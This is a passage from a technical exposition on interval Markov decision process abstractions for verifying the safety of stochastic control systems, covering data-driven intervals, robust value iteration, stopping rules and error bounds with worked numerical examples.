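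The regions must also allow for differences between actions. Nazeri and colleagues add a second Lipschitz constant times the distance between the recorded action and the action being analyzed. For a trained network, the analyst can use the largest distance between the recorded action and any action the network takes in the cell.

### What the published constructions achieve

Nazeri and colleagues tested their method on a car that moves in a plane between obstacles, with noise on its speed, steering and position. They divided the plane into 144 cells and each cell into nine pieces, then drew 200 million samples, about 1,300 for each combination of piece and input. Building the model took 72 minutes. Without the division into pieces, the regions were so large that the bounds were vacuous.

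They state a confidence of 95 per cent, based on an error probability of 0.05/10,000 per interval and 8,199 transitions in the finished model. This count seems too small, because their program chose the car's inputs by comparing 121 candidates on the same data, which favours candidates whose estimates are too good by luck. A union bound over all the candidates would cover about 23 million intervals and widen each one by roughly a quarter. The problem doesn't arise in verification, where the policy fixes the input.

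Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate a separate set of intervals for each coordinate, as in the product-form model of Mathiesen and colleagues. They assume independent samples, noise that is independent across coordinates, and a known Lipschitz constant for each coordinate. Their union bound covers every cell and action, so the guarantee also holds for a controller chosen with the same data. The table gives the guaranteed probability (%) of completing a task, at an overall confidence of 95%. "Flat" is the 2025 method, which uses one interval per pair of cells.

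| System | Samples per cell and action | Flat | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 state variables | 1,000 | 35 | 49 |
| | 25,000 | 89 | 91 |
| Unicycle, 3 state variables | 1,000 | 0.1 | 27 |
| | 25,000 | 86 | 92 |
| Planar robot, 4 state variables | 1,000 | out of memory | 50 |
| | 25,000 | out of memory | 87 |

The smaller number of intervals explains only part of the gain. For the planar robot, the factored model has 6,750 times fewer intervals, but the samples needed for a given Hoeffding half-width grow with the logarithm of that number, so the saving is only about 27 per cent. Projecting onto single coordinates also helps, because a region counts towards a lower bound if it fits inside the target along one axis, whereas the flat method requires it to fit along all four.

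The planar robot still needs 182 billion samples, 25,000 for each combination of its 810,000 cells and nine actions. Verifying one fixed policy would take about a ninth as many, but even that is feasible only in a simulator.

Intervals built with Lipschitz constants may have a lower bound of 0, because a region can intersect a target without fitting inside it. Bahmani and colleagues contrast this with the case of known linear dynamics and unknown noise, where enough samples can ensure that every interval either is exactly 0 or has a positive lower bound. A calculation over k steps can use both kinds of intervals.

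### Intervals learned while a policy trains

A *shield* is a program that blocks overly risky actions while a policy trains or runs. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield can use an interval model learned from data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples for each state and action before training, and computed Clopper–Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. Shields built from the observed fractions alone frequently missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes, while those built from intervals met it. The researchers tested each configuration on only 15 runs, averaged over three training seeds.

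In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the intervals during training, by default every 1,000 episodes. They assume the possible transitions are known. The Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed so wide that no action counted as safe enough under the shield, so their default method starts from a guessed interval and moves its ends towards the observed fraction. This method converges with unlimited data but has no guarantee for a finite sample.

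Their printed Hoeffding formula omits the square root that *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (2023) includes. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.00001, the printed version gives a half-width of 0.0006 instead of 0.025. The error may be only in the text. The repeated updates also reuse the full error allowance, so Kueffner and colleagues' objection applies here too.

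### How the guarantee fails

**Dependent samples.** Suppose a drone logs 100 flights of 100 steps each, and the wind stays constant during each flight. The 10,000 samples then contain only about 100 independent observations of the wind, so the half-width of the interval should be 0.25 instead of 0.025. The analyst can detect this dependence by comparing flights. If an event has probability 0.1 and the samples are independent, its frequency per flight should have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Frequencies near 0 on most flights and near 1 on a few mean that the samples are dependent. Steady wind also violates the model's assumption that disturbances are independent, unless the state includes the wind.

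Data that contain only states and next states describe the policy that controlled the system when they were recorded. If the policy is later retrained, the calculation still gives a bound that looks valid, but it applies to the old policy. If the actions were also recorded, comparing them with the current network's actions in the same states reveals the change. With recorded actions, the Lipschitz method also enlarges the regions to cover the difference, so the bound stays valid but becomes looser. When a policy is trained with a shield, it also determines where data accumulate. In an aircraft simulation, Brorholt and colleagues found that frequently visited states came to look safer than less explored ones, whose intervals were still wide. The shield could then keep the policy on a mediocre route.

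All the experiments above used simulated data, so their guarantees apply to the simulator, which may differ from the real world. More simulated samples don't help, because the interval narrows around the simulator's probability. Suppose a transition has probability 0.01 in the simulator and 0.03 in reality. With 1,000 simulated samples, the upper end of the interval is typically about 0.032, so the interval still contains the real value. With 10,000, the upper end is about 0.015, and the real value falls outside. A modest number of real samples can expose the error. In 1,000 of them, we would expect the transition to occur about 30 times, and if its true probability were 0.015, the chance of seeing it at least that often would be below 0.001.

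The largest slope in the data usually underestimates the true Lipschitz constant, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. If the analyst used 0.5 instead of 0.9 for the drone, the upper end of the interval would fall towards 0.006 as the data grew, although the true maximum is 0.011. In a simulator, one can start two runs at different points with the same noise and check whether they separate faster than the constant allows. On a real machine nobody can repeat the noise, so the error may stay hidden until failures exceed the bound. Nazeri and colleagues list statistical methods for estimating the constant, but these need further assumptions about the dynamics, and the analyst has to add their probability of error to the total. A robot that hits a wall may have no finite constant, since two almost identical starts can end in a collision and a near miss.

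## Solving the interval model step by step

Once every transition has an interval, whether it comes from the network, a known noise distribution or data, what remains is a calculation on a finite model. *Robust value iteration* starts with a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time. The upper bound U(c, k) for cell c with k steps left is:

- U(c, k) = 1 for every k, if c contains an unsafe state.
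- U(c, 0) = 0 for every other cell.
- U(c, k) = max Σ q(c′) · U(c′, k − 1) in all other cases, where the maximum runs over the feasible distributions q in c.

A *sweep* applies the last line once to every cell, so k sweeps give the upper bound for k steps. A second run computes the lower bound L, using a minimum instead of the maximum and assigning the value 1 only to cells that are entirely unsafe.

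The result is the exact maximum for the interval model, even against an adversary that remembers the whole run. With no steps left, the adversary has nothing to choose. With k steps left, it picks some q, and after the move to c′ it can't achieve more than U(c′, k − 1), whatever it remembers. Its probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most Σ q(c′) · U(c′, k − 1), which is at most U(c, k).

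A model with two safe cells, s₁ and s₂, and one unsafe cell serves as the example:

| | To s₁ | To s₂ | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s₁ | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.4] | [0, 0.1] |
| From s₂ | [0.3, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.3] |

### The inner problem as a linear programme

Every update contains a small optimization problem. Let V(c′) be the value of successor c′ from the previous sweep, and let l(c′) and u(c′) be the ends of its interval. The task is to

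maximize Σ q(c′) · V(c′) subject to l(c′) ≤ q(c′) ≤ u(c′) for every c′ and Σ q(c′) = 1.

Both the objective and the constraints are linear in q, so this is a linear programme, and at least one corner of the ambiguity set is optimal. The set at s₁ has four corners, written here as probabilities for (s₁, s₂, unsafe): (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). In the second sweep the values V are 0.1, 0.3 and 1, so the corners give 0.14, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.27. The largest of these, 0.27, is the upper bound for two steps.

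Listing the corners is practical only when there are few successors. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, note that at each corner at most one probability lies strictly inside its interval, and that the number of corners can grow exponentially. A general linear programming solver doesn't need the list, but it would have to run once for each cell in every sweep, or 70,000 times for 10,000 cells and 7 steps.

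### Filling the successors in order

Givan and colleagues found a much faster method, which needs only a sorted list. To maximize:

1. Sort the successors by value, highest first.
2. Give each successor its lower probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability from the top of the list, raising each successor to its upper probability before moving on to the next, until nothing is left.

At s₁ in the second sweep, the order is the unsafe cell, s₂, then s₁. The lower probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. The unsafe cell can take 0.1 of this and s₂ can take 0.3, leaving none for s₁. The resulting distribution, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), gives the highest value of the four corners. Sorting the list from lowest value to highest gives the minimum instead.

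An exchange argument proves that the method is optimal. Let q* be the distribution it produces and q any other feasible one. Both sum to 1, so some successor i has less probability under q than under q*, and some successor j has more. Since q*(i) > q(i), q*(i) is above its lower end, so i received extra probability in step 3. Since q*(j) < q(j), q*(j) is below its upper end, so j was not full. The method fills successors in order, so i comes before j in the list, and V(i) ≥ V(j).

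Shifting probability from j to i until one of them matches q* keeps the distribution feasible and does not lower its expected value. Each shift makes at least one more successor match q*, so finitely many shifts turn q into q*. Therefore, no feasible distribution has a higher expected value than q*.

For instance, (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) is feasible at s₁ and gives 0.195. Shifting 0.05 of probability from s₁ to the unsafe cell raises this to 0.24, and then shifting 0.15 from s₁ to s₂ raises it to 0.27.

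In pseudocode, the whole calculation of the upper bound is:

```
fill(order, lower, upper):
    q = copy of lower
    rest = 1 - sum(lower)
    for c in order:
        extra = min(upper[c] - lower[c], rest)
        q[c] = q[c] + extra
        rest = rest - extra
    return q

upper_bound(k):
    U[c] = 1 if c contains an unsafe state, otherwise 0
    repeat k times:
        new = copy of U
        order = all cells, sorted by U, highest first
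        for every cell c without unsafe states:
            q = fill(order, lower[c], upper[c])
            new[c] = sum of q[d] * U[d] over all cells d
        U = new
    return U
```

For a cell with m successors, sorting takes on the order of m log m operations and filling takes on the order of m. All cells use the same values, so the program can sort them once per sweep for the whole model. If each cell has only a few successors, sorting each cell's successors separately is faster. Either way, the time for a sweep is roughly proportional to the number of transitions, and the cells can be processed in parallel. Besides the model, the program has to store only the values from the current and previous sweeps.

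Two published versions need small corrections before anyone programs them. Haddad and Monmege's preprint swaps the upper and lower probabilities in its formula for the successor that is only partly filled, so the probabilities at s₁ in the second sweep would add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The pseudocode in the survey by Suilen and colleagues doesn't check for the end of the successor list, so for a cell that stays where it is with probability 1, the program would try to read a second successor that doesn't exist.

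### The example in full

The sums below show the three sweeps with the maximizing order. The terms in each sum are for s₁, s₂ and the unsafe cell, in that order, and each term is the chosen probability times the value from the previous sweep.

| Steps | Upper bound from s₁ | Upper bound from s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45 |
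| 3 | 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.415 | 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.561 |

The minimizing order gives the lower bounds:

| Steps | Lower bound from s₁ | Lower bound from s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.13 + 0 × 1 = 0.042 | 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.151 |

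In the first sweep, s₁ and s₂ both have the value 0, so their order makes no difference. In every later sweep, s₂ is the more dangerous of the two. The method uses the values only to sort the states, so the adversary picks the same distribution in every sweep.

### Several choices in one cell

In an interval MDP, the update solves the inner problem once for each choice, then takes the largest result for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower bound. Randomizing among the choices can't help the adversary, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

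Suppose s₁ consists of two pieces, A and B. Piece A has the intervals used so far. From piece B, the probability of moving to s₁ is in [0.1, 0.3], to s₂ in [0.7, 0.9], and to the unsafe cell in [0, 0.05].

| Steps | Piece A | Piece B | Upper bound from s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.464 | 0.464 |

With one step left, A is worse because it is more likely to cause immediate failure, but with more steps left, B is worse because it usually leads to s₂, where later failure is more likely.

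One could merge the two pieces by taking, for each successor, the smallest interval that contains both of its original intervals. The bound would still be sound but looser. For two steps it would be 0.35 instead of 0.315, because the adversary could combine A's higher probability of immediate failure with B's high probability of moving to s₂.

The worst distribution can depend on the number of steps left, even without additional choices. In the earlier example with a fixed and a changing adversary, the order of u and v in the sorted list reverses when the number of steps left drops from three to two.

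A complete record of the adversary's behaviour therefore needs one entry per cell and step. The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) returns such a table of choices when it designs a controller for a fixed horizon, and a single column when the horizon is unlimited. A program that computes only the bound can discard each distribution after using it.

### Other properties over a fixed number of steps

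A *reach-avoid* property concerns the probability of reaching a goal within k steps without first entering an unsafe state. The recursion is the same, except that goal cells keep the value 1 and unsafe cells keep the value 0. For a lower bound, a cell counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and as a goal cell only if it lies entirely inside the goal and contains no unsafe state. All other cells start at 0 and follow the update that takes a minimum.

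The probability of staying safe for k steps is 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so its lower bound is 1 − U and its upper bound is 1 − L. In the example, a run from s₁ stays safe for three steps with probability between 0.585 and 0.958.

One can also ask for the probability that the system is in some set at exactly step k, rather than at any step up to k. The cells in the set then have the value 1 only at the start, and every sweep updates them like the other cells.

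Some requirements depend on more than the present cell. Suppose that s₂ is a warning zone, and that a run also fails if it spends two consecutive steps there. We can add the missing information to the state, so that the model remembers whether the system was in s₂ at the last step. From s₂, another move to s₂ now counts as a failure. The upper bound for one step from s₂ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, because the adversary can put 0.4 on s₂ and 0.3 on the unsafe cell. For two steps from s₁ the bound is

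0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43,

compared with 0.27 before.

In general, a finite automaton reads the labels of the visited cells and tracks a run's progress towards violating the requirement. The *product* model has one state for each pair of a cell and an automaton state, and the property becomes reachability of a rejecting pair. Suilen and colleagues describe this reduction for temporal logic in robust MDPs. The transition intervals stay the same, but an automaton with ten states can make the model ten times as large.

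### What goes wrong without a step limit

With a fixed horizon, the program stops after k sweeps, but with an unlimited horizon it needs another stopping rule. Discounting makes such a rule easy to find because it guarantees that each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor, which is not guaranteed without a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each sweep reduces the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size, so less than 0.003 per cent of the original error remains after 100 sweeps.

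Wu and Koutsoukos instead prove convergence by showing that values starting from 0 outside the target set never fall between sweeps and, as probabilities, can't exceed 1. But this doesn't show how close the values are to their limit after a given number of sweeps.

Many programs stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small tolerance. In the two-cell example, a lower-bound run with a tolerance of 0.05 would stop after the second sweep, which changes the values by 0.02 and 0.03, and report 0.02 for s₁. With an unlimited horizon, the true value is 1, because the system keeps returning to s₂ and each visit carries a risk of at least 0.1, so it eventually fails whatever the adversary does.

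A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Haddad and Monmege built a chain of 21 states with an arm on each side of a starting state. From the start, the system enters either arm with probability 0.5. At every further state it advances with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the start. One arm ends in the target, so by symmetry the probability of reaching it is 0.5. The widely used model checker PRISM, with a tolerance of 0.001, stopped after 10 sweeps and reported 0.00098. When the stopping rule used relative instead of absolute change, PRISM stopped after 780 sweeps and reported 0.198. Both times, its output said that the calculation had converged.

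In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried an example of this kind with 41 states. The correct answer is again 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.194 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks, not only on artificial examples.

Values that start at 0 approach the answer from below, so if the run stops early, a lower bound is still valid but an upper bound may be too low. To fix this, Haddad and Monmege propose *interval iteration*, which runs a second calculation that starts from 1 and approaches the same answer from above. The program stops when the two values are close enough, and the answer is certain to lie between them. On the chain with 21 states, this took 10,548 sweeps and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

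The calculation that approaches the answer from above can get stuck. Suppose a cell has two choices. The first keeps the system where it is, and the second makes it unsafe or permanently safe with probability 0.5 each. The maximum failure probability is 0.5, but if the calculation starts from 1, the first choice keeps the value at 1 forever. Haddad and Monmege therefore look for groups of states that the system can be made to stay in forever. For a maximum, they merge each group that also has an exit into a single state and remove the choices that never leave it. For a minimum, they give such groups the value 0, unless they are part of the target. In an interval model, whether the system can stay in a group depends on the distribution as well as the choice. They find the groups in polynomial time without listing the corners.

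They also prove a limit on the number of sweeps. If η is the smallest positive transition probability and the system can always reach a final state within I steps, a gap of at most ε takes no more than

I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

sweeps. For the chain, with η = 0.5, I = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is about 70,700, or almost seven times the number actually needed. The limit grows exponentially with I, and so does the true number for this chain, since lengthening both arms by one state requires one more success in a row and roughly doubles the time. Wu and Koutsoukos state that the number of sweeps is polynomial in the size of the model, which can't be right in general if chains like this one exist.

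Baier and colleagues later extended interval iteration to expected costs, where 0 and 1 no longer serve as starting values. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) provides a version with formally verified code. For unlimited horizons, *IntervalMDP.jl*, as published in 2024, still stops when the values change by less than a set tolerance in one sweep.

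None of this is necessary for a fixed k, and one of the techniques for unlimited horizons can make the bounds wrong. To converge faster, Baier and colleagues let a sweep reuse values that it has already updated. With a fixed horizon, this counts extra steps. If the first lower-bound sweep in the two-cell example updates s₂ to 0.1 and then uses that value for s₁, s₁ gets 0.02. This is not a valid lower bound for one step, because the intervals allow a probability of 0. The pseudocode avoids this error by writing the results of each sweep to a separate array.

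### Ambiguity sets that are not intervals

The recursion works for any ambiguity set, as long as the sets of different cells are independent and the inner problem can be solved. For the L1 sets from the section on data, sorting the successors by value is again enough to solve it. If d is the permitted L1 distance from the observed distribution, the adversary adds d/2 to the probability of the most dangerous successor, or less if that probability would exceed 1, and takes the same total amount from the least dangerous ones. For example, if the observed distribution over (s₁, s₂, unsafe) is (0.65, 0.3, 0.05), d is 0.2, and the values are 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the worst distribution is (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), which gives an expected value of 0.295.

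Puggelli, Li and colleagues, in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, treat a wider class of convex sets. One is the *likelihood set*, which contains every distribution that explains the observed transitions well enough:

Σ h(c′) · log q(c′) ≥ β,

where h(c′) is the observed frequency of moves to c′, and a lower β permits more distributions. *Ellipsoidal sets* approximate likelihood sets with a quadratic constraint. Both are less conservative than intervals, which allow each probability to take its extreme value regardless of most of the others. The boundaries of these sets are curved, so they don't have a finite list of corners, but a convex solver can find the maximum to within any given error. The time it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the number of digits of accuracy.

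For an upper bound, it matters which number the solver returns. The best distribution found so far may fall short of the maximum, and its value would then be too low. The *dual* problem gives a number that is never too low. For intervals it is easy to write down. Since the probabilities sum to 1, any number λ satisfies

Σ q(c′) · V(c′) = λ + Σ q(c′) · (V(c′) − λ).

Replacing q(c′) by its upper end where V(c′) is above λ, and by its lower end where V(c′) is below λ, can only increase the right-hand side, and the result no longer depends on q. At s₁ in the second sweep, λ = 0.5 gives

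0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.33,

which is a valid bound but a loose one. The best choice is the value of the successor at which the ordering method runs out of probability. Here that is s₂, and λ = 0.3 gives exactly 0.27. If each inner problem of a k-step calculation is off by at most ε in this safe direction, the final bound is too high by at most kε.

For unlimited horizons, Puggelli and colleagues combined the dual problems of all cells into one large convex programme, which needs no sweeps and no stopping rule beyond the solver's accuracy. They thereby proved that checking PCTL properties without step limits takes polynomial time for all these sets, including intervals, for which the best earlier upper bound was co-NP. The programme had mixed results against sweeps when they timed it on a consensus protocol against PRISM, which solved the easier problem without uncertainty.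 On a model with 47,132 states and transitions, the convex programme took 2.1 seconds and PRISM took 196. On one with 14 million, PRISM took 31 minutes and the convex programme exceeded the one-hour limit.

A single model can also combine different kinds of sets. Puggelli and colleagues modeled a protocol by which devices choose network addresses, using a likelihood set for message loss and an interval for the choice of address. The worst-case probability of missing the deadline was up to 15 times the value computed without uncertainty.

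### Very long horizons

With a step limit of k, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and proportional to k. This makes it *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning polynomial in the number k but not in the number of digits needed to write k. For example, a horizon of 1,048,576 steps takes only 21 digits to write in binary, and adding one more digit doubles the number of sweeps.

For an ordinary Markov chain, repeatedly squaring the matrix of transition probabilities avoids computing each step in turn. The first squaring gives the probabilities for two steps, the second gives those for four, and 20 squarings cover 1,048,576 steps. Puggelli and colleagues point out that this fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the adversary may use a different matrix at each step.

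There is probably no comparable shortcut for models with choices. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that, when the horizon is written in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move in an MDP is EXPTIME-complete for rewards and EXPTIME-hard for reachability within the horizon. EXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The result settled a question open since 1987, when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Part of the difficulty is that the numbers get long. A value that halves at every step needs about one more binary digit each time, so exact values after a million steps may have a million digits.

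The result also applies to interval models, because an ordinary MDP is an interval MDP whose intervals have zero width. But it concerns exact optimality, and a safety bound can be rounded in the safe direction, so the length of the numbers is not an obstacle in practice. The number of sweeps can still make the computation slow. For a controller that makes 100 decisions per second, computing a bound for one hour of operation takes 360,000 sweeps over the whole model.

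## Why the bounds widen with coarser cells and longer horizons

Robust value iteration solves the finite model exactly, so any gap between the bounds comes from the model. Part of the gap reflects real differences between states in the same cell. The rest arises because the model does not record where in its cell the system is, so the adversary can choose new transition probabilities at every step.

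### Differences between states in one cell

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half their L1 distance, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of successors. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between two feasible distributions in the same cell, across all the cell's choices.

For the drone in the corridor, the next position is 0.9x + w, where w has standard deviation 0.2. If two positions are h metres apart, the means of their next positions are 0.9h apart, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most

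0.4 × 0.9h / 0.2 = 1.8h,

where 0.4 is the peak of the standard Gaussian density. With exact transition intervals, a cell of width h obeys the same limit. For the cell [0.4, 0.6] the limit is 0.36, and δ is in fact 0.34. Halving the cell halves the limit.

The formula multiplies the cell width by the sensitivity of the closed loop, here 0.9, and divides by the standard deviation of the noise, so a system with less noise needs smaller cells. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the distributions of the next positions of two drones starting at opposite ends of the cell would barely overlap, and the difference between them would be nearly 1.

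A policy that switches sharply between actions causes the largest differences near its decision boundary. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), where x is the distance past the boundary, and accelerates otherwise. The table shows how much the braking probability varies across a cell of width 0.2.

| Steepness β | Cell centred on the boundary | Cell centred 0.5 away |
|---|---|---|
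| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.96 | less than 0.000001 |

The steep policy is almost constant in most cells, but at the boundary it needs cells about ten times narrower to vary as little within a cell as the gentle policy does. If the policy is deterministic, the variation at the boundary is 1 however small the cell is, unless a cell edge runs exactly along the boundary. Dividing the cell into pieces and treating each piece as a separate choice does not reduce δ, because the adversary chooses the piece.

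Cells that contain both safe and unsafe states also widen the gap. Suppose the drone's grid had a cell from 0.9 to 1.1. For the upper bound, every position above 0.9 would count as unsafe, and the one-step failure probability from x = 0.6 would rise from 0.011 to 0.036. For the lower bound, only positions above 1.1 would count, and the probability from x = 0.4 would fall from 0.0007 to 0.0001. A cell edge at 1 avoids both errors, but rectangular cells cannot exactly match the edge of a round obstacle.

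### Forgetting the position

Suppose a deterministic system starts at x = 0, moves by the rule x′ = x + 0.1 and is unsafe when x ≥ 1. It becomes unsafe at step 10.

With cells of width 0.5, some states in [0, 0.5) move to [0.5, 1) in one step, and some states in [0.5, 1) become unsafe in one step. The adversary can combine these moves to make the system unsafe at step 2 by treating it as near the top of its cell before each move, although no real run is there both times. For the lower bound, the adversary keeps the system near the bottom of the first cell forever.

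| Cell width | Upper bound becomes 1 at step | Lower bound becomes 1 at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never |
| 0.2 | 5 | never |
| 0.04 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

Cells of width 0.1 give the exact answer because every cell moves exactly onto the next one. Cells of width 0.04 are smaller but don't line up with the movement, so the system can advance by either two or three cells per step.

In the drone example, we can measure this effect separately from the differences between states within a cell. For two steps from the cell [0.4, 0.6], the model with cells of width 0.2 gives bounds of 0.003 and 0.064, a gap of 0.061. The true failure probability rises from 0.006 at x = 0.4 to 0.034 at x = 0.6, so differences between states account for 0.028 of the gap and this effect accounts for the other 0.033.

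The remainder comes entirely from discarding the drone's exact position within a cell. For the upper bound, the adversary's first-step choice is exactly the distribution of a drone at x = 0.6. But when the drone lands anywhere in [0.8, 1], the model assigns it the failure probability of a drone at 1, which is 0.31, even though a drone at 0.8 has a failure probability of only 0.08.

Models built from successor regions, like Bacci and Parker's, have no fixed grid, but they lose information in a similar way. In the cruise problem, a cell might cover 1 metre of gap and 1 metre per second of speed. Under a fixed sequence of actions, the gaps reachable from that cell span 8 metres after seven steps, because a difference in speed changes the gap again at every step. The reachable states form a thin slanted strip, but the model treats the whole rectangle around the strip as reachable, and that rectangle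 has eight times the strip's area.

### How the gap can grow with the horizon

Let G(k) be the largest gap U(c, k) − L(c, k) over all cells, and suppose that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. Then

G(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^k.

The proof is by induction. With no steps left, both bounds are 1 for unsafe cells and 0 for safe ones, so G(0) = 0.

For k steps, take a safe cell c. Let q be the distribution that gives its upper bound, q′ the one that gives its lower bound, and t the total variation distance between them. For each successor c′, let m(c′) be the smaller of q(c′) and q′(c′). These shared probabilities sum to 1 − t, and the gap at c is

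Σ m(c′) · [U(c′, k − 1) − L(c′, k − 1)] + Σ [q(c′) − m(c′)] · U(c′, k − 1) − Σ [q′(c′) − m(c′)] · L(c′, k − 1).

The shared probabilities contribute at most (1 − t) · G(k − 1). The rest of q has total probability t and no upper bound exceeds 1, so it contributes at most t. The last sum is never negative, so subtracting it can't increase the gap. Therefore

U(c, k) − L(c, k) ≤ t + (1 − t) · G(k − 1) ≤ δ + (1 − δ) · G(k − 1).

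The second inequality holds because t is at most δ and the expression does not fall as t rises. Rearranging gives 1 − G(k) ≥ (1 − δ) · (1 − G(k − 1)), and applying this k times proves the claim.

In the model with two safe cells solved earlier, δ is 0.3 in both cells.

| Steps | Limit on the gap | Actual gap from s₁ | Actual gap from s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.250 | 0.320 |
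| 3 | 0.657 | 0.373 | 0.410 |

The limit is loose here because the proof treats every difference between q and q′ as a difference between certain failure and certain safety. In the example, much of the difference is in how likely the system is to go to s₁ rather than s₂, whose upper bounds with two steps left are 0.27 and 0.45. But no better limit is possible without more information about the model, because a chain that crashes at each step with a probability anywhere in [0, δ] has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of exactly 1 − (1 − δ)^k.

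If kδ is small, the limit is close to kδ. For δ = 0.01, it is 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100 steps, which take one second for a controller that makes 100 decisions per second.

Cells with both safe and unsafe states weaken the result. If no feasible distribution gives such cells a total probability above β, the same proof yields a bound of 1 − (1 − δ − β)^k for all other cells, provided that δ + β is at most 1.

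The actual gap between the bounds can shrink at longer horizons. If a car crashes at each step with a probability in [0.05, 0.2], the gap after k steps is 0.95^k − 0.8^k. It peaks at about 0.50 after nine steps and falls to 0.08 after 50. By then both bounds are above 0.9, because the car almost certainly crashes eventually.

### What a target gap costs

Suppose that δ grows in proportion to the cell width h, so that δ = r · h for some rate r. To keep the gap below ε, the limit kδ requires cells of width about

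h = ε / (k · r).

If the state space has n dimensions and each side has length 1, the number of cells is about (k · r / ε)ⁿ. For k = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, each axis needs 100 parts. That makes 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10⁸ in four, and a full transition table for the four-dimensional grid would have 10¹⁶ entries. Doubling the horizon k in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16.

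The drone has r = 1.8 and its corridor runs from −2 to 1, so keeping the gap at or below 0.1 over ten steps requires about 540 cells.

The estimate gives a number of cells that guarantees the target gap, but fewer may be enough, since the actual gap can be far below the limit. It also assumes that all cells are the same size, although many of them may hardly affect the result.

### Published error bounds

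Before interval models became common for continuous systems, researchers often replaced each cell with a single representative point. This produces an ordinary Markov chain, whose failure probability is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true probability, so it needs a separate error term.

Abate, Katoen and colleagues, in *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems* (2010), proved such an error term for the probability of staying inside a bounded safe set. In the simplest case, the error after k steps is at most

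k · K · h, with K = (steepest slope of the transition density) × (volume of the safe set).

Here h is the largest cell diameter, and the slope measures how fast the probability density of the next state changes as the present state moves. The error bound grows by K · h at each step, because replacing a state with its representative point changes the true probability by at most K · h, and the error from later steps adds to this change.

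An analyst chooses the acceptable error and derives the cell size from it. Suppose the acceptable failure probability is 4 per cent and the grid guarantees an error of at most 1 per cent. If the chain's failure probability is at most 3 per cent, the system meets the requirement. Abate and colleagues point out that this margin may exclude a large set of safe starting points if the failure probability hardly changes between them.

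The systems can also switch between modes, such as a heater being on or off, and sharper switching again requires smaller cells. In the heating example, two rooms each have a thermostat whose switching probability depends on the temperature. With the steepest setting for a threshold of 19.5 degrees, this probability changes by up to 1.28 per degree. For an error of 0.1 over 100 steps, the switching term alone would require cells no wider than about 0.0002 degrees.

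The constant K overestimates the error because it is the steepest slope times the volume of the whole safe set, although the density changes appreciably only where the system is likely to land. Soudjani and Abate, in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification* (2013), therefore use a separate slope for each pair of cells. For each source cell i, they sum slope × volume over all target cells to get a local constant Kᵢ. The error is then at most k times the largest Kᵢ · hᵢ, where hᵢ is the diameter of cell i. They also give a version with one slope per source cell, which takes less computation.

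For the drone over ten steps, the results compare as follows:

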